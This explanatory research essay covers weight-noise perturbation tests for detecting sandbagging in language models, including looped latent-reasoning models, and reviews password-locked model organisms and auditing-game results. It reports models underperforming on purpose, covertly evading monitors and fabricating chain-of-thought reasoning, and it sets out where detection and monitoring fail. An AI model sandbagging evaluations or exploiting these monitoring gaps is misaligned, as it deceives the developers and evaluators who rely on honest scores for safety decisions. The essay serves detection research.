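# Weight-noise and perturbation tests for sandbagging in latent-reasoning models

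## Sandbagging, latent reasoning and the case for a test that reads no reasoning

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, whether the AI model or its developer chooses it. For example, a model is sandbagging if it could answer 80 of 100 exam questions correctly but gets only 40 right on purpose. If it gets 40 right because a badly worded prompt confused it, researchers call this benign under-elicitation, since nobody intended the low score.

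The weight-noise test is a proposed way to detect sandbagging. Testers add random noise to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and check whether its score rises. Noise should lower an honest model's score, but it may raise a sandbagging model's score if it damages whatever holds the score down before it damages the underlying ability. Because the test uses only weights and scores, it is interesting for latent-reasoning models, which do much of their reasoning in internal vectors rather than in written text.

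### Why a low score matters

Developers of advanced AI systems run dangerous-capability evaluations, sets of questions and tasks that test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. They use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, says the easiest argument to make is the inability argument, that the system lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe in any plausible deployment. Schulz writes that developers had mostly relied on this argument until then, although some models were already becoming too capable for it.

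A failed test is the evidence that a model cannot do a task, but a model can also fail a test by withholding an ability it has. A developer that mistakes this for inability may release the model without the safeguards that a higher score would have triggered.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, reports that Astra could strategically underperform without being detected when staff pushed it to evade monitoring in adversarial tests. The newsletter Transformer quotes the model's system card on covert sandbagging: "we would likely be unable to catch it." These tests measured what Astra can do under instruction, which is weaker evidence about what it does unprompted, and OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, has nonetheless said he is very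 worried that Astra sandbags on safety tasks it dislikes. OpenAI concluded that the results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond the model's written reasoning.

### Weights, activations and model organisms

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A language model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input on the way to an answer. For example, a network with a single weight of 2, which multiplies the input, turns a 3 into an activation of 6 and a 5 into 10. Changing the weight to 2.1 changes both results and every later one, whereas changing the 6 to 6.3 affects only that computation. The weight-noise test disturbs weights, but much of the research on noise in latent-reasoning models disturbs activations, so its results do not necessarily apply to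 the test.

To find out whether a detector works, testers need a model whose true ability they know. They build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a behaviour, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. For sandbagging, the standard organism is the password-locked model, which hides an ability unless a set string is in the prompt. If the string is "blue heron", the model answers a chemistry question correctly when those words come before it and incorrectly when they are missing. Comparing the model's scores with and without the password shows how much it is holding back. An easier method is to tell an ordinary model in its prompt to do badly. Tice and colleagues (2024) tried the weight-noise test on both prompted and password-locked models in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*.

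Researchers can share such organisms fairly freely. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) accompanies a set built from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and points out that the training only weakens these models, so no organism is more capable than its public original. Studying an organism cannot establish whether a model that came to sandbag without being trained to would do so through the same internal mechanism.

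### How latent-reasoning models compute

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, its working state for that token is a vector, a list of perhaps two thousand numbers. After the last layer, it picks the next token and starts again. Every token therefore gets only as many steps as there are layers, which is too few for a hard problem. The usual remedy is the chain of thought, in which the model writes down an intermediate result and then uses it as input for the next step (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Latent-reasoning models get the extra steps without writing down intermediate results.

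**Looped models** apply the same block of layers several times for each token. Asked for the currency of the country where Mount Fuji is, an ordinary model might write "Mount Fuji is in Japan" before it writes "yen". A looped model could in principle identify Japan on one pass and the yen on the next, and write only "yen". Repeating the block adds computation without adding weights. Ouro-1.4B, one of the best-studied examples, has 24 layers, and its developers trained it to run them four times, so each token goes through 96 layers of computation.

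Loops differ in how they treat the prompt, and Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, sort eight looped models by this difference. In a carry loop, such as Ouro or LoopUS, the prompt enters once and afterwards exists only in the changing state. With *h*ₜ for the state after *t* passes, the rule is

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₜ).

In a toy case, the state is a single number. The prompt sets it to 8 and each pass halves it, giving 8, 4, 2, 1. After the first pass the 8 is gone, and the current number holds all that remains of the prompt.

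A re-read loop, such as Huginn or Parcae, receives the prompt again at every pass and starts from random numbers. Three parts do the work: an opening set of layers turns the prompt into a vector *e*, the looped core updates the state, and a closing set of layers turns the final state into a prediction. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the core's update as

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *Ah*ₜ + *Be* + *R*(*h*ₜ, *e*),

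where *A* sets how much of the old state survives, *B* sets how strongly the prompt enters, and *R* stands for the transformer layers themselves. Drop *R*, set *A* and *B* to one half and let the prompt be 8. A loop that starts at 0 then runs 4, 6, 7, 7.5, and one that starts at 20 runs 14, 11, 9.5, 8.75. Both are heading for 8. Developers of re-read models train for this independence from the starting point, and they vary the number of passes at random during training so that the answer also holds at any sufficient depth. Huginn's core has only four layers, but it averaged 32 passes in training.

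In Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model reasons in **continuous thoughts**. It uses its final internal vector directly as the next input, where an ordinary model would first turn that vector into a token. Asked to add 17, 25 and 30, an ordinary model may write "42" and then read it back. A continuous-thought model passes on a vector from which it can compute 72, and "42" need not appear anywhere. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) goes further, with a model that carries its state across every token of the prompt and response. With 12 layers in the recurrent part, the chain of computation would be 1,200 layers long after 100 tokens, although each token still passes through only 12. Zhang notes that the gains in reasoning have yet to be established.

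**Adaptive depth** means that the number of passes varies with the input. After each pass, a trained component called the exit gate uses the current state to estimate whether to stop. The model might stop after one pass on the word "the" and use all four on a digit in a long sum. Ouro and LoopUS have such gates; Huginn and Parcae do not.

**Diffusion language models** produce an answer by iterative denoising. A six-word answer, for example, begins as six blanks. The model may fill in the two words it is most confident about on the first step, two more on the second, and the last two on the third. The same network runs at every step, so this is also repeated computation with shared weights, but each step works on the whole draft rather than the state of one token. The half-filled drafts are a kind of text, but they show only the order in which the words appeared, not why the model chose them.

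The loops may do less reasoning than the designs suggest. Olszowiec and colleagues tracked the most likely next token from pass to pass, and six of the eight models had settled 76 to 89% of answer tokens on the first pass. Harder mathematics problems hardly changed the pattern. Only Huginn settled its answer tokens gradually, reaching 90% after eight to eleven of its 16 passes.

### What written reasoning leaves out

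A monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch sandbagging only if the decision to underperform shows up in the text, and even in ordinary models it may not. Schulz reviews evidence that considerations missing from the chain of thought can determine an answer, and that some written reasoning justifies the answer after the fact. The 2026 paper *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* also cites work by Li and colleagues in which frontier models sandbagged past chain-of-thought monitors 16 to 36% of the time by fabricating their reasoning.

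Schulz gets around this by separating tasks that a model can do in its head from tasks that require it to write. Current models tend to report their steps faithfully on tasks that require writing, because they need the notes. A safety case could then rest on two claims: the model cannot do anything catastrophic without its chain of thought, and a monitor will catch dangerous reasoning within it. Latent reasoning weakens the first claim by increasing what a model can do in its head. The first claim also depends on a low score, this time on a test without written reasoning, and Schulz lists sandbagging among the reasons such a score might be too low.

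The size of the shift has been measured in one recent model family. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports experiments on a research variant of this looped model with an adjustable number of loops. The experiments measured the variant's time horizon without a chain of thought, which is the difficulty of the tasks it can manage, expressed as the time they take a person. This rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. With more loops, the variant's written reasoning grew shorter but stayed legible, and its results on sabotage tests showed no upward trend.

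Thirty-seven seconds is probably long enough to sandbag, though not to plan a complicated crime. To fail a multiple-choice question on purpose, a model has to recognise the right option and pick another, which is much easier than the dangerous tasks the evaluation is meant to measure. This is an inference, since Thinking Machines Lab's figures do not cover sandbagging. It suggests that a chain of thought could stay legible, and even faithful on hard problems, without revealing whether the model is sandbagging.

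*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online essay, argues that total depth matters much more for monitoring than how a model achieves it, so a 32-layer model that runs twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Its main concern is that a developer could train a model for many loops, deploy it with few, and increase the number when competition demands it. The point about depth seems right, and it means that latent reasoning worsens a problem that ordinary models already have.

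It is also unclear whether testers can read the internal states instead. Olszowiec and colleagues cite work that could decode Ouro's states directly but found no clear latent chain of thought in Huginn's. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes, simple classifiers that look for a given property in a model's activations, at every loop depth of a model that had been given a chance to exploit leaked rewards. The probes separated the cases perfectly at every depth, but control probes given only the input did too, which means the loop's states had contributed nothing. Fatima's model had just 2.3 million parameters (weights), so the result is more a caution about the method than evidence about large models.

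The weight-noise test does not require testers to know where or in what form the model holds the decision to underperform, and the result does not depend on the model's explanations. Testers do need access to the weights and a task with a score. They also need a way to interpret a rise in that score when noise is added, because sandbagging is not the only possible cause. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) found the method unreliable and unable to distinguish sandbagging from benign under-elicitation.

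### Latent-reasoning models in late 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, latent reasoning in language models was mostly confined to small research systems. The eight looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues compared have between 1.3 and 3.5 billion parameters. Yao, Du and colleagues (2026) list several more in *ARLoop*, including Nanbeige4.2-3B and LoopCoder-v2, and note that many developers release only the weights or nothing. Before their own 1.2-billion-parameter model, Huginn was the only one whose developers had published everything, including the training data and code.

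Looped models grew larger with two commercial releases in November. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini with open weights on 20 November. It has 26.4 billion parameters and runs its middle layers three times for every token. It resolved 48.2% of tasks on the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. Three days later, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, its first looped model. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters and notes that the announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model itself. Z.ai said at the launch that it would release the weights after further safety work (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

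| Model | Parameters | Passes per token | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 in training | open |
| LoopUS | 1.7 billion | up to 20 | open |
| Parcae | 1.3 billion | 8 on average in training | open |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training | open |
| ARLoop | 1.2 billion (larger version) | 3 | open |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 3 | open |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 2 | not released as of 23 November 2026 |

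GPT-6 Astra may belong on the list. In September, the technology news outlet *The Information* reported, based on one anonymous source, that Astra uses a looped design. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it and said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI's account of Astra's undetected sandbagging does not mention architecture, so nobody outside the company can say whether looping contributed to it.

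### No direct test so far

As of early December 2026, arXiv seems to have no paper reporting a weight-noise test on a sandbagging latent-reasoning model. Someone may have run such a test and described it on a forum, or not described it at all. The published weight-noise tests for sandbagging used ordinary transformers. The closest work on latent-reasoning models comes from Olszowiec and colleagues, who injected noise into the states, not the weights, of eight looped models to see whether answers and refusals survived. None of those models was built to sandbag.

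The missing experiment looks feasible, because Ouro, Huginn and Inkling 2 Mini all have open weights and researchers already know how to password-lock an open-weight model. Only the developers of GLM-5.4 and Astra could run the test on those models today. Until someone runs it, any prediction of the result has to combine measurements of sandbagging in models without loops with measurements of noise in looped models that weren't sandbagging.

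## How the weight-noise test works

Tice and colleagues presented the weight-noise test at NeurIPS in 2025. The test is based on two premises. Adding noise to a model's weights rarely improves the performance of an honest model, and it sometimes disrupts deliberate underperformance before it damages the model's ability.

### The procedure

The test uses a set of questions with known answers and has six steps:

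1. Ask the unaltered model all the questions and record its score, *b*.
2. Choose a noise scale σ. For every weight, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it to the weight.
3. Ask the noised model the same questions and record its score.
4. Go back to the original weights and repeat with other noise scales. Tice and colleagues swept σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001.
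5. Repeat the sweep with other random numbers. Tice and colleagues used five seeds, where a seed is a number that determines which random numbers the computer draws.
6. Take the best score under noise, *m*, and compute the improvement ratio, φ = *m*/*b*.

The noise stays the same while the model answers all the questions, so each draw in effect creates a new model that behaves slightly differently. With 100 noise scales above zero and five seeds for each, a full sweep covers 500 such models. If the original model scores 40% and the best of the 500 scores 58%, φ is 58/40, or 1.45.

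A rough calculation shows how strong this noise is. Suppose one number inside the network is the sum of 4,096 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. The inputs are about 1 in size and the weights about 0.02, with random signs. The sum is then typically about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28 in size. Noise with σ = 0.001 changes it by about 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064, or 5%. At σ = 0.0001 the change is 0.5%, and at σ = 0.01 it is 50%. Every layer adds its own errors to those it receives, so the sweep runs from noise that has little effect to noise that is likely to make the model unusable.

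### Results on prompted, trained and uninstructed sandbagging

In the simplest design, the prompt tells the model to do badly. Tice and colleagues ran Llama-8b with and without such a prompt on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on many academic subjects. The best noised version of the honest model scored 5.5% higher than the original (φ = 1.055), which can happen by luck when a tester picks the best of many scores. The best noised version of the sandbagging model scored 45% higher than the original (φ = 1.450).

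Tice and colleagues also tested password-locked models, whose underperformance is trained into the weights. Noise raised these models' scores considerably too, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* later reported much weaker signals from models trained to sandbag than from models prompted to do so.

The third design comes closest to the case that worries evaluators, because the model underperforms even though the "no-goal" prompt does not instruct it to. The researchers gave Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, 30 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. It got 66.6% right without noise and 100% at the best noise setting, so φ was 1.5.

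That is a rise from 20 correct answers to 30, on a small set of questions and with a single model. Luck is still an unlikely explanation. A model that gets two thirds of such questions right on average, with independent answers, has at most a 1 in 190,000 chance of getting all 30 right in one run. Over 500 runs, the chance of at least one perfect score is at most about 1 in 400. The result is good evidence that noise released an ability the model already had. It is weaker evidence about intent, since a confusing prompt could also cause a low score that noise raises.

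The largest ratio Tice and colleagues report is 10.286, for a sandbagging Phi-3-medium. Because no score can exceed 100%, the model must have scored below 9.8% without noise. A rise from 7% to 72% would produce this ratio, but so would a rise from 1% to 10.3%, a gain of only about nine percentage points. When *b* is close to zero, φ mostly reflects how small *b* is, so this ratio does not mean that noise worked seven times as well on Phi-3-medium as on Llama-8b.

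A very low baseline can also produce a high φ when the model has recovered no ability. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right. A model that gets 9% right must be avoiding the correct answers, and noise that destroys its knowledge altogether can lift it to 25%, as long as it still names one of the options. φ would then be about 2.8. The 9% score would be suspicious even without noise, because a model that merely lacks the knowledge should not do so much worse than chance. Testers should therefore report *m* and *b* as well as their ratio.

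Finally, Tice and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, to recognise sandbagging from a model's response to noise. They tested it on models that were entirely absent from its training data, and it was right 96.2% of the time. Each model's scores have recognisable patterns, so a classifier trained on data from Llama-8b could learn what that model's honest scores look like without learning anything about noise. The design does not test how the classifier would do on a kind of sandbagging that was missing from its training data.

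### How often noise helps an honest model

Llama-8b's honest ratio of 1.055 fits the premise that noise rarely helps an honest model. More recent work suggests the premise needs qualifying, especially for larger models.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) searched for noise that improves a model. They made 500 noised copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models at σ = 0.001, which is within the range of the weight-noise test. The share of copies that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

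These shares include copies that only matched the original. If noise only moved the score slightly up or down at random, slightly more than half of the copies would match or beat the original. The 64% is therefore mainly evidence that noise of this strength does little harm to a large model. But Gan and Isola also counted the copies that improved by at least a set margin, such as 5%, and the share of these copies also grew with model size.

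The researchers got much larger gains by selecting and combining the copies. They made 5,000, kept the 50 that did best on 200 practice questions, and let these vote on each answer. This raised the score of the base version of OLMo-3-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 31.3% to 59.3%. The new score is 1.9 times the old one, a higher ratio than the sandbagging Llama-8b's. Gan and Isola considered and rejected the idea that the noise might have undone sandbagging, as it did in the work of Tice and colleagues. OLMo's developers have published its training data and methods, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform.

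Some of the gain came from correcting the format of answers. On GSM8K, a strict grader rejects a correct number if the model does not put it after a particular symbol. For Qwen2.5-3B, the vote raised the score to 86.7%. Questions that the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly contributed 19.0 percentage points, and questions it had got wrong contributed 12.3. The formatting failures were benign under-elicitation, which the noise incidentally corrected.

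Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced these gains and then got similar ones without changing the weights. A language model picks each token using scores, called logits, that it gives to every token in its vocabulary. For each copy of the model, the researchers drew one random number per token and added it to that token's logit at every step. One copy might therefore be more likely to use the word "therefore" throughout its answers, and another less likely. Selection and voting then worked as before. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when the noise was added to all the weights.

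They explain this with a first-order approximation. For small σ, the logits of a noised model are roughly

ℓ(*x*; θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(*x*; θ) + σ*J*(*x*)ε,

where *x* is the input, θ stands for the weights, ε is the list of random numbers, and *J*(*x*) describes how sensitive each logit is to each weight. To a first approximation, then, weak weight noise acts by making some tokens a little more likely and others a little less. This can be enough to improve an honest model's score. If a slight preference for one token leads the model to write out its working or put the answer in the expected place, it may get the question right without having become any better at maths.

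A related explanation is that models already have many abilities that a small change can bring out. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, compared ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to a task, with a much simpler method that adds one fixed vector at each layer, the same for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6% with the fixed vectors and to 74.5% with a standard form of fine-tuning. If adding a fixed vector is enough to bring out an ability, random noise will sometimes shift the model partly in the same direction. This happens less often than the raw scores suggest. When Gröger and colleagues tested the 20 best of 300 noised models on new GSM8K questions, only about a fifth still beat the original.

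The weight-noise test doesn't combine the copies' answers by voting, so it should produce smaller gains in honest models than these experiments did. Gan and Isola found that the best single copy improved much less than the group of 50. The premise is probably sound when an honest model already attempts the task properly and answers in the right form. It is least reliable when an honest model scores low for a trivial reason, and an unexpectedly low score would also make a tester suspect sandbagging.

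### Why underperformance might break before ability

The test also assumes that noise can break the underperformance while leaving much of the model's ability intact. *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, an early workshop paper by Tice, Kreer and colleagues, gives the original reasoning: underperforming on purpose may add a layer of complexity, which could make the underperformance less stable.

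When a model sandbags by avoiding correct answers, a simple argument suggests that noise should disrupt the sandbagging more easily than the underlying ability. To avoid correct answers reliably, the model has to work out the answer and then decide to give another one. Anything that breaks its ability to find the answer also breaks the avoidance, but the decision can fail while the ability stays intact. Suppose the decision has two parts, noticing that the password is missing and switching to a wrong option, and each part survives the noise 60% of the time. If they fail independently, both survive only 36% of the time. The argument does not cover a model that sandbags by guessing, which requires no knowledge of the answer. Solving a maths problem also takes many steps, any of which can fail, so the complexity of the decision does not by itself show that noise will disrupt the sandbagging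 first.

A small replication, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, shows what can go wrong in practice. Its author gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the first 350 questions of GSM8K under two prompts, one asking for its best work and the other asking it to be much less capable than normal. Both prompts told it to reason step by step. The author then added noise at five strengths with ten seeds, scaling up the same random numbers for each strength.

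The sandbagging model recovered its ability with some seeds but not others. Its most common way of sandbagging was to skip the reasoning and write down a guess, and the noised versions that reasoned more often scored higher. In these cases the noise only had to stop the model from starting its reply with the answer, not repair a faulty calculation, and a small change in the logits of the first token could do that. This was a weak form of sandbagging, which suggests that some of the test's success on prompted models comes from how crudely they underperform. The author also saw examples that looked more careful, such as a single mistake in otherwise sound working, but could not be sure that they were deliberate.

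*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* offers further support from the internal states of three models with seven to eight billion parameters. For each layer, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors when it was honest and when it was sandbagging, and took the line between the two averages as the sandbagging axis. In their account, early layers set a vector's position along this axis to its sandbagging value, and a later layer determines the answer from it.

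To test this, they ran the model in its sandbagging condition and set the number back to its honest value at one layer, without changing the weights. This restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs with prompted, fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained sandbaggers. The median run closed 96% of the gap between the sandbagging score and the honest one. The edit worked only between the last layer that wrote the sandbagging value and the first that acted on it. So in these models, the decision to underperform is separate from the knowledge of the answer and can be removed without harming that knowledge.

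Random noise is much less precise than this edit because it affects all directions equally. Whether it reveals the ability depends on how far each part of the model is from its tipping point. Suppose the model sandbags as long as its value on the axis is above 0, and that value is now 3. If noise shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, it falls below 0 in about 0.1% of draws. With a standard deviation of 3, that rises to 16%. If the model's knowledge of the answer can withstand shifts of this size, noise will reveal the ability in about one draw in six. If smaller shifts destroy the knowledge, noise will reveal nothing, even if the knowledge and the sandbagging are cleanly separated in the model.

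This would explain why only some seeds work. A random shift is as likely to push the number up as down, so underperformance that depends on a single threshold fails in at most half of the draws. Underperformance that depends on several parts can fail more often. If each seed has a 16% chance of working, five seeds have a 58% chance of including at least one that works, and ten seeds have an 82% chance.

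Sandbagging can also be much harder to undo. The researchers built a fourth kind of sandbagger by circuit breaking, a form of training that pushes the model's internal vectors far from their normal values whenever the password is missing. The change runs through a whole band of layers, and correcting the axis at any single layer failed. They did not try weight noise on this model, but it seems harder to undo with noise as well, because the noise would have to reverse a change to the whole vector at several layers at once.

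### A toy model of the two failure points

A toy model makes the dependence on both premises explicit. It is an illustration and does not come from measurements. Let *g* be the chance that the underperformance survives the noise, *b* the score when it does, and *c* the score that the remaining ability allows when it does not. The expected score is then

score = *g* · *b* + (1 − *g*) · *c*.

For example, a model might score 20% while sandbagging and keep enough ability under noise to score 50%. If the underperformance survives the noise 30% of the time, the score is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50% = 41%, and φ is 2.05. If it survives 95% of the time, the score is 21.5% and φ is about 1.08. The hidden ability is the same in both cases, but in the second φ is close to that of the honest Llama-8b.

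The table shows two such models across a sweep of noise levels. Both are capable of scoring 80% before noise is added, and both lose ability at the same rate. The questions are open-ended, so a badly degraded model cannot gain points by guessing between options.

| Noise | Ability left (*c*) | Fragile underperformance | Sturdy underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | *g* = 1, score 20% | *g* = 1, score 20% |
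| weak | 75% | *g* = 0.7, score 36.5% | *g* = 0.99, score 20.6% |
| medium | 50% | *g* = 0.3, score 41% | *g* = 0.95, score 21.5% |
| strong | 10% | *g* = 0.1, score 11% | *g* = 0.6, score 16% |

When the underperformance is sturdy, only strong noise breaks it fairly often, and noise that strong leaves almost no ability to reveal. The test gives a signal only if the underperformance fails at a lower noise level than the hidden ability does, however large that ability is.

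Dividing the formula by *b* and rearranging it gives

φ − 1 = (1 − *g*) · (*c*/*b* − 1).

The rise in score is the product of how often the underperformance fails and how far the remaining ability exceeds the sandbagging score. A low baseline makes the same rise look larger in φ. If *g* stays at 0.95 and *c* at 50%, but the model scores only 5% while sandbagging, φ is 1.45, the same as for the sandbagging Llama-8b, even though the score has risen by just over two percentage points and the underperformance is no more likely to fail than before.

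The toy model treats *b* as fixed, although noise can also damage a model that is still sandbagging, and it assumes that the underperformance and the ability fail independently. It is still useful for comparing architectures, because a design can change the result through *g*, *c* or both.

### Adding the noise through low-rank adapters

Tice and colleagues also describe a variant that leaves the original weights unchanged. It borrows from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models efficiently. LoRA takes a layer's matrix, or grid, of weights and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, whose shared dimension *r* is called the rank. The tester fills *B* and *A* with random numbers and can swap in a new set without restoring the original weights each time. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, generating a separate random number for each weight takes about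 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* at rank 16 need only 131,072 in total.

The difficulty is to choose noise of comparable strength. If the numbers in *B* and *A* have a standard deviation of σ_LoRA, each number in their product is a sum of *r* terms, and each term multiplies two random numbers. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is therefore *r* · σ_LoRA⁴. Tice and colleagues assume that the two kinds of noise correspond when

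*r* · σ_LoRA⁴ = *r*² · σ_direct²,

where σ_direct is the noise scale in the ordinary test. Solving this gives their conversion, σ_LoRA = *r*^(1/4) · √σ_direct.

The factor *r*² on the right is an assumption about scaling. Matching the variances directly means setting *r* · σ_LoRA⁴ equal to σ_direct², which gives σ_LoRA = *r*^(−1/4) · √σ_direct. The published conversion gives a σ_LoRA that is √*r* times larger, which makes the standard deviation of the noise in the weights *r* times larger. With a rank of 16 and σ_direct = 0.0001, the published conversion gives σ_LoRA = 0.02 and weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.0016. Direct matching gives σ_LoRA = 0.005 and the intended standard deviation of 0.0001.

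Direct matching seems the better default because it keeps the typical push along any single direction the same as in the ordinary test, which is what matters if the decision to underperform sits on one axis. Low-rank noise affects fewer directions at once, which could justify a stronger setting. But that problem shrinks as the rank grows, because the product becomes more like ordinary independent noise, while the factor *r*² grows. Confirming that direct matching is better would require an experiment that runs both kinds of noise on the same sandbagging model.

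The choice of formula does not invalidate results from the low-rank variant. φ uses the best score from the whole sweep, so a wide enough sweep will still pass through the useful strengths, and comparisons between models at the same rank remain fair. However, the steps may be too large. At rank 16 under the published conversion, the first step adds noise of 0.0016 to the weights, and each further step adds the same amount. If a model stops underperforming at 0.0005 and loses its ability at 0.001, the sweep skips the whole range in which noise would have raised the score.

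## Where the test fails on ordinary language models

After Tice and colleagues, other researchers tried the weight-noise test on models trained to sandbag and got much weaker results. The most detailed evidence comes from an auditing game, in which one team prepares models, some with a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find the flawed ones.

### Cedar, Oak and three decoys

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran the game with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, and published it in December 2025 as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. An honest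 model could score at most five points below the model it came from.

The red team made both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cedar imitates the smaller model on many kinds of task unless its password, a string of otherwise unused tokens, comes before the system prompt. Oak holds back only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles that a model solves with software tools. Its password is the indentation of the tool descriptions. Oak tends to make faulty tool calls with the usual four spaces and does better with two.

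The honest models had features meant to arouse suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple occasionally switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was the small Llama with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so it had 73 billion parameters but was only as capable as a model with eight billion.

The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. The blue team did not try weight noise. The researchers tried it after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging, so even a clear success would not have shown that the blue team could have won with it.

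### What noise did to the sandbaggers

The researchers used the low-rank variant of the test on Cedar and Oak, with and without their passwords. They did not test Baobab, Maple or Yew, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often the test would have flagged the decoys as suspicious.

The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 ± 0.116 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 ± 0.076 on tasks where they were not. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.018). For models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

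A real difference between averages can still be of little use for judging a single model. The ± figures must describe how much individual cases vary, because averages with errors that large could not produce such a low p-value. If the ratios are normally distributed, a randomly chosen sandbagged task has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen honest one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

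Low starting scores may also explain part of the difference, because they inflate the ratio. Cedar solves 31% of the hacking puzzles without its password and 58% with it. A chance gain of three percentage points would give a ratio of 1.10 without the password and 1.05 with it. These ratios are close to the two averages, even though neither gain comes from uncovering hidden ability.

Cedar's ratio reached 1.25 on two tasks, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning problems) and GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions). But noise also raised scores when the password had unlocked the model, often by almost as much. Oak's results are harder to interpret because the researchers count its tic-tac-toe gains as a success on a sandbagged task, but write elsewhere that Oak sandbags only on the hacking puzzles. If the second statement is correct, the tic-tac-toe gains were a false alarm.

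### False alarms from benign under-elicitation

The researchers compared each ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task. Larger shortfalls tended to come with larger ratios (correlation 0.74), and the relationship was about the same with and without the passwords. The ratio therefore seems to reflect how far a model falls short of its ability, whether or not anyone intended the shortfall.

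Oak shows how this could mislead an auditor. The original Llama scores 88% on BIG-Bench Hard, but Oak scores 80% with or without its password. This loss was a side effect of training that the red team did not intend. Noise raised Oak's score on this task considerably, so an auditor relying on the ratio might have wrongly concluded that Oak was sandbagging on it.

Low starting scores probably explain part of this correlation too. That does not help the test, because a low starting score is not evidence of intent to sandbag.

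For some decisions, the cause of a low score hardly matters. If noise reliably brings out a dangerous ability, the first score was too low, and the developer should plan for the higher one. The cause matters more when the developer is deciding whether to trust the model, because a bad prompt can be corrected, but a model that hid one ability on purpose may be hiding others.

### Training on one correct demonstration

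Training restored far more of the models' ability than adding noise did. The researchers chose a question that Claude Opus, a stronger model, consistently got right and the suspect model consistently got wrong. They trained the suspect model on Opus's answer for up to 64 rounds and kept the version that did best on the whole evaluation. The blue team did not have time to do this for every task, so the researchers completed the remaining tasks after the game.

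The table shows the tasks on which Cedar and Oak hold back by more than five points. The last column is the score with the password divided by the score without it. A weight-noise test would give this ratio if it recovered exactly the hidden ability.

| Model and task | Without password | With password | After one demonstration | Ratio at full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 90% | 92% | 1.20 |
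| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37% | 45% | 54% | 1.22 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF | 31% | 58% | 59% | 1.87 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 1.63 |
| Oak, Intercode CTF | 28% | 41% | 64% | 1.46 |

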